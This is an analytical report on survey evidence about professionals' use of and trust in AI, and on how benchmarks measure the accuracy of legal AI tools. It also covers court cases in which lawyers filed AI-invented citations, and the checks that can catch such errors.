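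A survey's results also depend on who answers. Suppose half of a profession uses AI every week, and these users are twice as likely as non-users to accept an invitation to a survey about AI. Two thirds of the respondents will then be users, however many people the company invites. The *Future of Professionals* report doesn't include the wording of its questions or explain how Thomson Reuters found its 1,816 respondents, so readers can't judge how closely they resemble their professions.

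Some polling organisations avoid much of this. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI Topline* (2026) prints each question with its possible answers and gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for its 5,119 adults. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a probability-based panel, meaning researchers select people at random instead of taking volunteers. But both surveyed the general public. About one US adult in 200 is a lawyer, so Annenberg's latest sample of 1,320 probably contains six or seven lawyers.

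Sponsors can influence results without falsifying anything, because they choose the questions and write the headlines. They don't always have an interest in making AI look good. In its foreword, Thomson Reuters argues that general-purpose AI is not enough for high-stakes professional work and recommends its own product. Connext Global (2026), which supplies remote staff, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work and reported that 64% expect the need for human review to grow.

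A sponsor's summary can also go beyond the survey data. The Thomson Reuters survey found that 34% of professionals use AI tools their organisation hasn't approved. The full report lists convenience, curiosity and pressure to keep up as possible reasons, but *Future of Professionals 2026* (2026), the company's article about the report, attributes the practice to frustration with approved tools or with the lack of a clear strategy.

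### Why people use tools they don't trust

Surveys often find high use together with low trust. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports on more than 400 engineering professionals and students surveyed by Omni Calculator, which publishes online calculators. The 6% are those who trust AI results "without hesitation", so at least 80% of the sample use AI but don't trust it that fully.

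Engineers can rationally use a tool every day without trusting its drafts if they check the results, as nearly nine in ten of them say they do. In Connext Global's survey, 57% said that fixing bad AI output takes at least as long as doing the work by hand, and the company warns that fixing can erase the time savings. That is true of the drafts that need fixing, but the tool may still save time overall. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand, a tool drafts it almost at once, a ten-minute check catches every bad draft, and a bad draft takes a full hour to fix. If 60 drafts in 100 are good, the average report takes 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34 minutes.

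Checking can't be the whole explanation, because many employees in the Melbourne study had skipped it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. People also have reasons to say they check when they don't. In WalkMe's survey, the share who admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year. Fewer people may have been doing it, or fewer may have been willing to admit it.

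Some people may use AI because they feel they have to. SHRM found that 45% of entry-level and early-career professionals feel pressure to use it. Workers traced the pressure to leadership (38%), direct managers (36%) and themselves (37%). Only 6% of workers in SurveyMonkey's survey are at a company that requires AI, but managers can apply pressure without a formal requirement. In SHRM's survey, 36% of AI users said their managers often bring up AI when discussing how productive they should be. Instructions from management don't explain the use of unapproved tools in the Thomson Reuters survey well, although a heavier workload might lead people to use them.

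Others may use AI only for tasks where mistakes do little harm. Among daily users in SurveyMonkey's survey, 51% use it for brainstorming and 49% for emails and messages. An engineer who lets AI write her emails but not calculate the load on a beam is behaving consistently. However, the most common use was research, at 64%, which could include looking up a restaurant or the safety standard for a bridge.

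All of these could be true of one person in the same week. Separate percentages for use and trust can't show which applies, because a respondent may be thinking of emails when she answers the question about use and of calculations when she answers the one about trust. It would help to ask each person which AI tool she last used and for what task, whether she had a choice, whether she checked the result, and how serious a mistake would have been.

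### Do ratings follow performance or expectations?

Even if a survey names the tool, people may rate it by what they have heard about it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with 162 US workers from the crowdwork site Prolific. Each participant first saw a page that named a model and gave scores for its abilities, then used one of six language models, three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. For a third of participants, the page was accurate. Another third, whom the researchers call "oversold", saw a page for a better model than the one they used. The rest, the "undersold", saw a page for a worse one.

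Participants then worked with the model on three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after the tasks, using one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. GPT-5 graded their finished work.

Before entering any prompts, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at an average of 5.46 out of 7, and the undersold group rated theirs at 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. Work quality rose with the model's actual capability, while the description had no detectable effect on quality.

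Morabito and colleagues also examined what predicted changes in participants' ratings of usefulness and intelligence. The quality of participants' work predicted almost nothing, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, neither distinguishable from zero. Much stronger predictors were whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and how much more confident they had become at working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

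The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the experiment is good evidence that a description can shift ratings. The finding about performance is weaker, because GPT-5's grades correlated only modestly (0.30) with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better, and noisy grades can hide a real relationship. It is also unsurprising that people who say a model exceeded their expectations then rate it higher than they did at the start. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two questions used different scales at different times, but the questions are still close in meaning. Funny acronyms also have no correct answer, while a tax adviser eventually learns if the authorities rejected a return. The researchers ran only one session and didn't ask about trust, so the study can't show how far descriptions still influence professionals after months of use.

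Survey answers about whether AI meets expectations need careful interpretation. Thomson Reuters found that AI meets or exceeds expectations for 66% of professionals whose organisation has a named AI strategy, against 22% where there is no active strategy, and concludes that having a strategy produces better outcomes. That may be true, but organisations with a strategy may also buy better tools, or may have told their staff what to expect.

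### A question with a checkable answer

Connext Global's survey came closest to asking about accuracy. In it, 37% of respondents said AI is right without fixes most of the time, 45% said sometimes, and 18% said rarely or almost never. But the published results don't specify which tools or tasks people had in mind, and "most of the time" could mean 55% or 95%. Two people who both think a tool is right 70% of the time could give different answers.

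To measure calibration, researchers could ask accountants, "Of 100 answers this tool gives to this task, how many are correct?" They would name the product, its version and a task, such as deciding whether a business expense is tax-deductible. They would also define "correct", perhaps as an answer that a senior accountant would sign without changes, and specify that the question is about the tool's output before anyone has checked it. They would then test the same version on a random sample of such cases from the accountants' own work, and subtract the tool's score from the accountants' average estimate.

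The average could still mislead. If a tool gets 70 out of 100 right, and half the accountants say 50 while the other half say 90, the average estimate is correct even though every accountant is off by 20 points. Researchers should therefore also report the typical size of individual errors, and offer a "don't know" option so that people with no idea don't write 50.

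## Do lawyers' doubts fit the measured accuracy of legal AI?

Most lawyers in recent surveys use AI, and most worry about its mistakes. Whether tests support the worry depends on the task and on what lawyers mean by distrust. For short research questions, the tests count against the belief that AI does worse work than a colleague would, but they support reading its answers before sending them to a client. Lawyers have stronger grounds for doubt when a question covers many states or when the tool has to produce a complete piece of work.

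### What lawyers report

Factor, which handles clients' contracts using AI and human reviewers, found in its 2026 survey that 83% of legal leaders had broad access to AI tools, up from 61% a year earlier. About 54% used them often, but only 22.1% had high trust in the output. Factor also gives a figure of 69.7% for work that needs "targeted edits or extensive rework". Artificial Lawyer reads this as a share of outputs, though it could be the share of respondents who usually have to edit. Either way, it isn't an error rate, because senior lawyers also edit good drafts by junior ones. Factor's own account, *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), adds that less than a third felt very confident using AI for legal work. Some of the rest may doubt their own skill more than the tools.

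In the LexisNexis UK survey, 69% used AI for legal research, 62% for summarising documents, and 53% each for drafting and document review. The share worried about inaccurate or invented output has risen from 57% to 83% since early 2024, although the models improved a great deal in that time. Worry can rise even if lawyers judge the tools accurately, because it depends on how many mistakes they expect to encounter as well as on the tools' error rate. If a lawyer uses a tool four times as often and its error rate halves, she encounters twice as many errors.

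Paragon Legal, which supplies lawyers to corporate legal departments, surveyed more than 250 legal professionals in autumn 2025. One in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work and 42% had little or no trust, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds*. Two thirds had overridden or corrected AI output, though this figure doesn't show how often they did so. About 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator.

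The respondents' distrust varied by task. ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI* reports that about a quarter had fully automated document classification, while 45% considered final contract approval off-limits. The 45% figure may have little to do with accuracy, because a company may want a person to be responsible for a contract however good the tool is.

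Morae's *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026) reports a larger survey, of 850 senior legal professionals, in which 33% trusted those results. Across three surveys with different samples and wording, between a fifth and a third of respondents expressed trust. However, all four sponsors sell human review, consulting or a database of legal sources, which look more attractive when lawyers distrust unaided AI.

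### Short research questions

In the October 2025 study by Vals AI, four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, while a group of lawyers scored 69%. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied the questions and reference answers. ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the questions in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%.

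On accuracy alone, the specialist products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. These percentages measure points earned, not the share of questions answered correctly. Evaluators gave each answer 0 to 3 points, with 2 for a correct answer with minor errors or omissions and 1 for an answer with faults serious enough to make it unreliable. A score of 80% could mean that 80 answers in 100 were perfect and 20 were worthless, or that 40 were perfect and 60 had minor faults. The difference matters to a lawyer because the first tool would mislead her badly one time in five, while the second would often need small corrections.

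One question in the study was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers' brief answer left out the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored between 80% and 100%. Another question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, because some took it to be about real estate and some failed to find the right provisions. Overall, the lawyers had fewer zero scores than the AI products, so their answers were more often incomplete than useless.

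According to Vals AI, the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9. Those margins would put AI ahead by about 21 points overall, but the totals differ by only five to nine points. The margins must have been calculated some other way, so the totals are the safer guide.

Several features of the study favour the AI products. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that the lawyers seem to have had no strong incentive to spend long on each question, and no supervising partner to send them back for more. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* reports that most of the questions appear to have been direct, with a single answer that took a lawyer less than an hour. Vendors could also withdraw their products before publication. Artificial Lawyer reports that at least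 one major vendor withheld its results, so the published scores come only from companies willing to publish them. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with at least one participant.

A second comparison found a much larger lead for AI. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools wrote short answers to 40 questions that students might ask in office hours. Two Google systems answered the same questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which answers from documents that the user supplies. In 2,918 blind comparisons, the professors picked the answer they would rather give a student. When choosing between an AI answer and a professor's, they picked the AI answer about 75% of the time. All 16 professors preferred the AI answers on average.

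The professors' preferences don't show that the answers they chose were correct. They had to choose one answer each time and could not call a tie. If both answers to every question had been right, or both wrong, AI could still have won 75% of the comparisons by being clearer or more thorough. Longer answers tended to win, although Salinas and colleagues found that length and other measurable features of style explained only part of AI's lead. Williams considers the design suitable for studying teaching but poorly suited to evaluating reliability.

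The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning, which is closer to a measure of error. They flagged 3.53% of AI answers and 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. The share of each professor's answers that were flagged ranged from 1% to nearly 40%, so a few weak contributors probably raised the average. A flag could mean that an answer was confusing or wrong, and the professors could only flag mistakes they noticed. They had also been told to write for about three minutes and do no research. That is fair for office hours, but a paying client expects a lawyer to do research.

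Julian Nyarko, who led the study, does not recommend adopting AI tutors wholesale, but he says in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that "blanket skepticism may be equally unwarranted". That seems right for short legal questions. Lawyers probably trust AI tools too little if they believe the tools answer such questions worse than an ordinary colleague would with the same limits on time and follow-up. Reading the sources before relying on an answer is still justified, because even the best product in the Vals AI study lost about a fifth of the points for accuracy.

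### Research that has to be complete

NotebookLM, which the professors liked so much, did badly in another test. Researchers and New Jersey's public defenders (state-funded lawyers for people who can't afford one) tried it on real work before building their own search tool. Experienced defenders submitted 100 queries to NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs. Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* that 66% of the answers had problems. Some contained invented citations or wrong references to the source documents. Others missed the legal context, or were incomplete, wordy or off the point.

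Wordy but correct answers counted as problems, so the 66% is not an error rate, and Stammbach and colleagues don't give separate figures for each kind of problem. They also didn't have defenders answer the same queries without AI. The two tests differ so much in their tasks and standards that 66% and the professors' 3.6% for NotebookLM can both be accurate. A student needs a sound explanation of a settled doctrine, while a defender needs the authority that governs her client's case and may have no use for an answer without it. Stammbach and colleagues cite interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research output. Those doubts fit the New Jersey defenders' results when they tried a tool on their own queries.

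*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, all from Vals AI, 2026) is a newer and much larger test with a similarly strict standard. It tested 13 AI models on 413 questions written by practising attorneys. The models could search the web and a free database of case law. For each question, the attorneys listed everything a correct answer must contain, an average of 9.4 items. An answer passed only if it contained all of them and its citations checked out.

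The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave passing answers to 42.9% of the questions, though the same set of answers earned 85.4% with partial credit. An answer had to meet every requirement to pass, and a model that independently meets each of nine requirements 91% of the time meets all nine only 0.91⁹ ≈ 43% of the time. Across all the models, answers lacked at least one of the highest-value items, such as the central legal conclusion, on 29.5% of questions.

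Another language model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. In a trial on 341 items, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys about as well as the attorneys agreed among themselves, so its grades are probably about right. Scores have risen since. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the live leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%, compared with 43.8% for Claude Opus 4.8.

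No lawyers took this test, and those in the 2025 study lost points for leaving things out, so the results can't show that AI does worse than a lawyer at such questions. But a lawyer who forwards the best model's answer unchecked will send out something incomplete or wrong more than four times in ten. These flaws can be hard to notice because, with partial credit of 85%, most of what she reads is correct. In Morae's survey, fewer than one in four respondents felt equipped to judge what they might be missing, which suggests that many lawyers recognise the problem.

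Lawyers often worry most about invented cases. The usual evidence for how often specialist tools hallucinate is a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues. Drozdov and colleagues give its result as hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial legal research tools, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites about one query in six. Those figures describe an earlier generation of products, so they aren't error rates for tools on sale today.

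The study is still relevant because it counted more than invented cases. The tools it tested use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents and then write an answer from what they find. This makes them more likely to cite a case that exists, but the case may not support the sentence it follows. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should count such an answer as a hallucination too. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking the Westlaw and LexisNexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The defender says a tool might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case that turns out not to say that. One lawyer's experience can't show how often this happens, but it shows why checking that a citation exists is not enough.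 Some lawyers have had to answer to judges for skipping even that check.

### Questions about several jurisdictions

US lawyers often need to know how a rule varies from state to state. In the October 2025 study, 14 questions involved more than one jurisdiction, and scores on them averaged 14 points lower than on the rest. Only ChatGPT showed no difference, though 14 questions are too few to say much about any single product. All participants, including the lawyers, struggled with the one question that required a survey of all 50 states.

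*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) provides far more evidence. The Stanford researchers compared tools from the two big legal publishers with STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to develop. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state's unemployment insurance law contains a given provision. The answer key came from a list that attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling each year. Both publishers advertise tools that can do such 50-state surveys quickly.

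| Tool | Correct answers | Listed provisions found | "Yes" answers that match the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

The two commercial tools have similar overall scores but need different checks. Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten of the provisions on the list, so a lawyer using it would mainly have to look for provisions it had left out. Westlaw AI found nearly all of them, but half of the provisions it reported were not on the list, so a lawyer using it would mainly have to read the ones it named. A lawyer who only distrusted AI in general wouldn't know which check to do.

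The official list also had gaps. It named ten states with programmes or laws that help unemployed people start a business. STARA found nine of them and five more that the attorneys had missed. When Afane and colleagues corrected for such omissions, STARA's score rose to 92%. But they corrected only their own tool's score, and some of the "errors" counted against the publishers' tools may also have been right, so the 92% is not comparable with the publishers' scores. Westlaw also limited queries to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

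Even with some allowance for this, a lawyer has good reason to doubt a commercial tool's 50-state survey. The difficulty extends beyond surveys of states. In the 413-question test, models on average passed 20.4% of questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, and 29.9% of the others. Every model did worse on the reconciliation questions. But the Department of Labor's omissions show that a survey done by hand may also be incomplete.

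### Document review

Reading a contract or a bundle of papers is in one respect an easier test for AI, because the tool already has the documents that contain the answer. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) summarises the first Vals AI study, which appeared in February 2025 and tested tools from Harvey, Thomson Reuters, vLex and Vecflow on seven tasks, including extracting facts from documents, answering questions about them and summarising them. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that at least one tool beat the lawyers at document questions and at summaries. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking changes in a contract) and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. AI tended to beat the lawyers on the easy cases and fall short on those that needed complex reasoning.

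Those tools are nearly two years old, and much of the newer evidence comes from vendors. LegalOn, which sells contract review software, tested 11 models in 3,282 head-to-head reviews and concluded that leading models still fail on important contract provisions when used without its software. LegalOn concedes in Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* that people will view a vendor's benchmark with some scepticism. More scepticism is warranted for a conclusion that favours the vendor's product than for the finding that models fail on their own, which other tests support.

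A benchmark by the company Percipient also found that results depend heavily on the subject. Sherman's *Frontier AI Models Struggle With Complex Legal Tasks, Benchmarking Study Finds* reports that most models scored high on the simpler tasks but struggled to average more than 84 points out of 100 on insurance coverage and more than 62 on employment work. This roughly matches how Paragon's respondents divide work, automating document classification but approving contracts themselves. Lawyers who expect AI to do worse than a person at extraction and summaries are probably too pessimistic. But there is too little independent evidence on current products to say they are wrong to expect the same when AI judges whether a clause is acceptable.

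### Drafting

Harvey, whose legal AI was among the products in the February 2025 study, has released a benchmark in which an AI model receives documents and has to produce finished legal work, such as a marked-up contract or a spreadsheet. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 120 assignments that Harvey keeps private. As of 19 November 2026, the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met all of an assignment's requirements only 27.1% of the time.

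By this standard, about 73 in 100 pieces of work from the best model need at least one change. Factor's figure for work that needs edits or rework was 69.7%. The two figures are close by coincidence, since the tools, tasks and definitions differ, but both suggest that AI drafts are usually mostly right and seldom finished. Lawyers who use AI for first drafts and expect to edit them are being realistic. In Paragon's survey, 58% of respondents would be uncomfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. That is also reasonable if they meant an unedited draft, but these results don't support it if they meant a draft that a lawyer had checked and corrected.

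A lawyer also can't infer a model's drafting ability from its general reputation. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models overall, completed only 5% of the same assignments in full. Harvey chose the tasks and the requirements, and Vals AI gives no score for lawyers, so the benchmark can't show how many of a junior lawyer's drafts would pass. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, suggest that AI may improve single tasks well before companies can use it instead of outside firms for complex legal work. All three work for micro1, which produces legal benchmarks, but they reach this conclusion without using them.

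### Are tools with legal sources more reliable?

LexisNexis found that most lawyers prefer AI grounded in legal sources. Tests can check the belief behind that preference more directly than they can check a general feeling of trust. Access to sources clearly matters. When Drozdov and colleagues took away the models' search tools, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8.7% of the questions, down from 42.9%. But it had been using the open web and a free database.

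The evidence that specialist legal products do better is mixed. In the October 2025 study, they scored six points higher than ChatGPT for the quality of their citations, but no higher for accuracy. In the law professors' study, NotebookLM could draw on the course's casebook, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better without it. On the unemployment insurance questions, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI both did worse than an earlier study's standard retrieval system, which was built on a general-purpose model. Lawyers are right to want a tool that looks up the law, and a specialist product may save them time checking citations, but they have much less reason to assume that its answers are more often correct.

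The publishers could supply better evidence. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from every task in the February 2025 study except legal research, and the October report on legal research did not include it. Thomson Reuters took part in February but is also missing from the October results. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes an evaluation Thomson Reuters published in August 2026, in which experienced attorneys reviewed its product's work on 50 complex tasks. The tasks came from the company's own benchmark, and Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice-president in charge of the product's reliability. A lawyer who trusts these products more than ChatGPT for research is therefore relying largely on the publishers' assurances.

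## Why do invented citations still reach the courts?

Most lawyers say in surveys that they worry about inaccurate or invented AI output, yet court records show that some keep filing briefs that cite cases that don't exist. A lawyer who cites such a case clearly hasn't read it, but the records are weaker evidence of why. They also contain few of the errors that a reader can't see on the page.

### How many cases courts have recorded

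In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began a database of similar cases in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was suspected but not confirmed.

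The database contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. By 23 November it contained 2,334, as Robert reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). About 60% of these date from 2026, but the number fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI tools and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

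Some of the fall may be due to delays in recording decisions. The total rose by 150 between the two dates, and at most 117 of the new entries can be from the fourth quarter, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 older decisions. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise further.

Demir (2026) counts 2,203 cases in *Commit or Abstain?*, while another recent paper, by Williams, gives 2,293 in the body and "more than 1,500" in the abstract. The two larger totals fall between the database's figures for 10 October and 23 November, so the papers probably used the same list on different days. The figure in Williams's abstract is presumably an older count.

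Most entries involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries in October, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. In the UK, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classifies 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving self-represented people and 18 as involving lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors.

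### What the count can't show

Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so the count can't be turned into an error rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, gives a figure of one in 41,000, based on about 955 recorded US cases and roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023. But many of those 40 million cases involved no AI, and the 955 include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. The rate among AI-assisted cases must be higher, though these figures can't show how much higher.

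Williams cites a study that comes closer to measuring AI use. In a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, a detector flagged AI-generated text in roughly 1% of those from 2023 and about 18% of those from 2026. Over the same years, US entries involving lawyers rose about ninetyfold, roughly five times the growth in the flagged share. Better detection probably explains some of that difference, so lawyers who use AI haven't necessarily become five times as careless. In 2023, judges had little reason to suspect that a cited case might not exist. Now they know to look, and people refer cases to Charlotin. If detection is still improving, the true number of invented citations could be falling faster than the count.

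We also can't tell from the count how much the average lawyer trusts AI. It has 587 lawyer entries for the whole country, while New York alone has more than 193,000 resident attorneys. The number could be this low because nearly all lawyers check every citation, or because many never check and courts catch few of them.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides filed briefs that cited invented cases. The *Sanctions Order* issued in June 2026 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes how this happened.

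The city's lead lawyer was a partner at a Texas firm that had started using AI research software about three months before the court raised the problem. The firm's written policy required lawyers to verify the software's output independently, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. She still filed two briefs with four citations to cases that the court could not find. She first told the judge that the software's designer had built it for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When the judge expressed concern, she said the software was supposed to cover the region.

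Withers's lead lawyer, who practises alone in Louisiana and had no AI policy, used a drafting program called First Drafts. She said she had not known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after the hearing, she filed two more documents in another court, both citing invented authorities.

Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the briefs. Neither had checked the citations or known that the lead lawyer had used AI. The judge removed all four from the case, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each, and barred the two lead lawyers from appearing in the district for two years.

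The lawyer at the Texas firm did no checking at all, and looking up the four citations would have shown that they were invented. Williams argues that the firm's policy told lawyers to verify but not how much checking this tool and task required. That is a fair criticism of many policies, but it doesn't explain this case.

### What the rules require

Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, advises lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and to match their checking to the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". The opinion doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what error rate would justify lighter checking.

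New York's court rule, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. It permits the use of AI and offers a model rule that each judge may adopt. If a judge adopts it, anyone who files a document prepared with AI must "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. A signature certifies that the review took place. These duties also apply to people without a lawyer. New York's policy for its own judges and staff is stricter and declares general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal research and writing.

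These rules regulate reliance on AI, not trust in it. So does Rule 11, the federal rule that the judge applied in Withers. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies having made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances". The standard is objective, so sincere trust in the tool is no defence. Judges can therefore often decide a case without establishing what the lawyer believed, so their orders provide limited evidence about overtrust.

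### Overtrust

Some lawyers seem to have believed that their tools were more reliable than they were. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues note in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they didn't know AI could invent material, or thought of it as a legal database like Westlaw. In a more recent case, described by Brinsa in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm cited nonexistent authorities across eight filings. The lawyer who used the AI said she had thought the product was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. If so, she overtrusted the product because she believed it performed a check that it didn't.

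Such statements are weak evidence, because a lawyer who faces sanctions has an incentive to plead ignorance. Ignorance also can't explain the documents that the Louisiana lawyer filed after her hearing in Withers.

A lawyer may be right about how often a tool invents a citation and still underestimate the risk that a whole brief contains one. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These models are now old, and Charlotin may be right that current tools do better.

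Even the lowest of these rates is a problem in a long brief. If a brief has 20 citations and errors occur independently, a rate of 1.23% gives a 22% chance of at least one hallucinated citation, and 6.57% gives a 74% chance. Errors probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower both figures. But a lawyer who correctly believes that almost 99 citations in 100 are real may not expect about one brief in five to contain a hallucinated one.

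Restrepo and colleagues suggest that a run of correct output also makes lawyers relax just before an error appears. They base this on a much simplified mathematical model of how a language model generates text, and did not observe any lawyers.

### Skipped checks

A lawyer can also doubt a tool and still not check its citations. Liu and colleagues list three US cases in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not carefully checking AI-generated citations. Yet checking whether a case exists usually takes little time, so by the checking rule it is worth doing even when the tool is very accurate. Vaquill found a median amount of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that record a penalty or fee award, and a suspension can cost a lawyer much more.

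But a lawyer who skips the check suffers only some of the consequences. In Withers, the judge had to cancel a scheduled trial. A lawyer who expects nobody to notice an invented case will also worry little about the penalty. She may be right, since nobody knows what share of invented cases courts catch.

Lawyers' confidence in their own legal knowledge may matter too. The city's lead lawyer in Withers stressed that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were not real. A lawyer who is already sure of the law may want only a citation for it, and see little reason to read the case. She would then be trusting her own judgement more than the software. The two local lawyers trusted their colleagues, and can't have overtrusted an AI tool they didn't know about.

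The best-supported explanation for why invented cases still reach the courts is that lawyers don't check them, which fits all four lawyers in Withers. Overtrust is one reason to skip the check, but the court records rarely show how often it was the reason.

### Checks that can't find the error

Looking up a citation shows only whether the case exists. In 933 of the 2,203 matters that Demir counts, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake with the check that can catch it. Liu and colleagues measured how well AI systems perform some of these checks.

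| Error | What finds it | Share found by GPT-5 with search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Looking up the citation | More than 80% |
| Altered quotation | Comparing it with the decision | 95% |
| Real case, wrong page | Reading the cited page | 53% |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | Reading the case | 83% |
| Case that a later court has overturned | A service that tracks later rulings | Not tested |
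| Missing case or argument | Redoing the research | Not tested |

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a court had decided. On a test set of 390 items, GPT-5 with search tools found the most errors, 84.4%, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained errors. It raised about 122 false alarms for every 100 errors in the test. Claude Code, running the Opus 4.8 model, found about 63% of the errors and raised about 20 false alarms per 100 errors. Ordinary briefs contain fewer errors than this test did, so an even larger share of the alarms would be false. Lawyers might ignore them, as clinicians do with medication alerts.

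Some false alarms arise because free databases are incomplete. CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, returned no match for 132 of the correct citations in the test set. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of these, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds. Similarly, a person without a lawyer or a paid subscription who looks up a case and finds nothing can't tell whether the AI invented it or the database lacks it.

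AI models often miss wrong page numbers, even when they have the text of the cited page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations by altering real citations. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case but, in court opinions, only 37% to 61% of citations to the wrong page of the right case. Models often accepted a wrong page because it was on the same topic. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but rejected 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 4% of the valid citations but missed nearly two thirds of the wrong pages.

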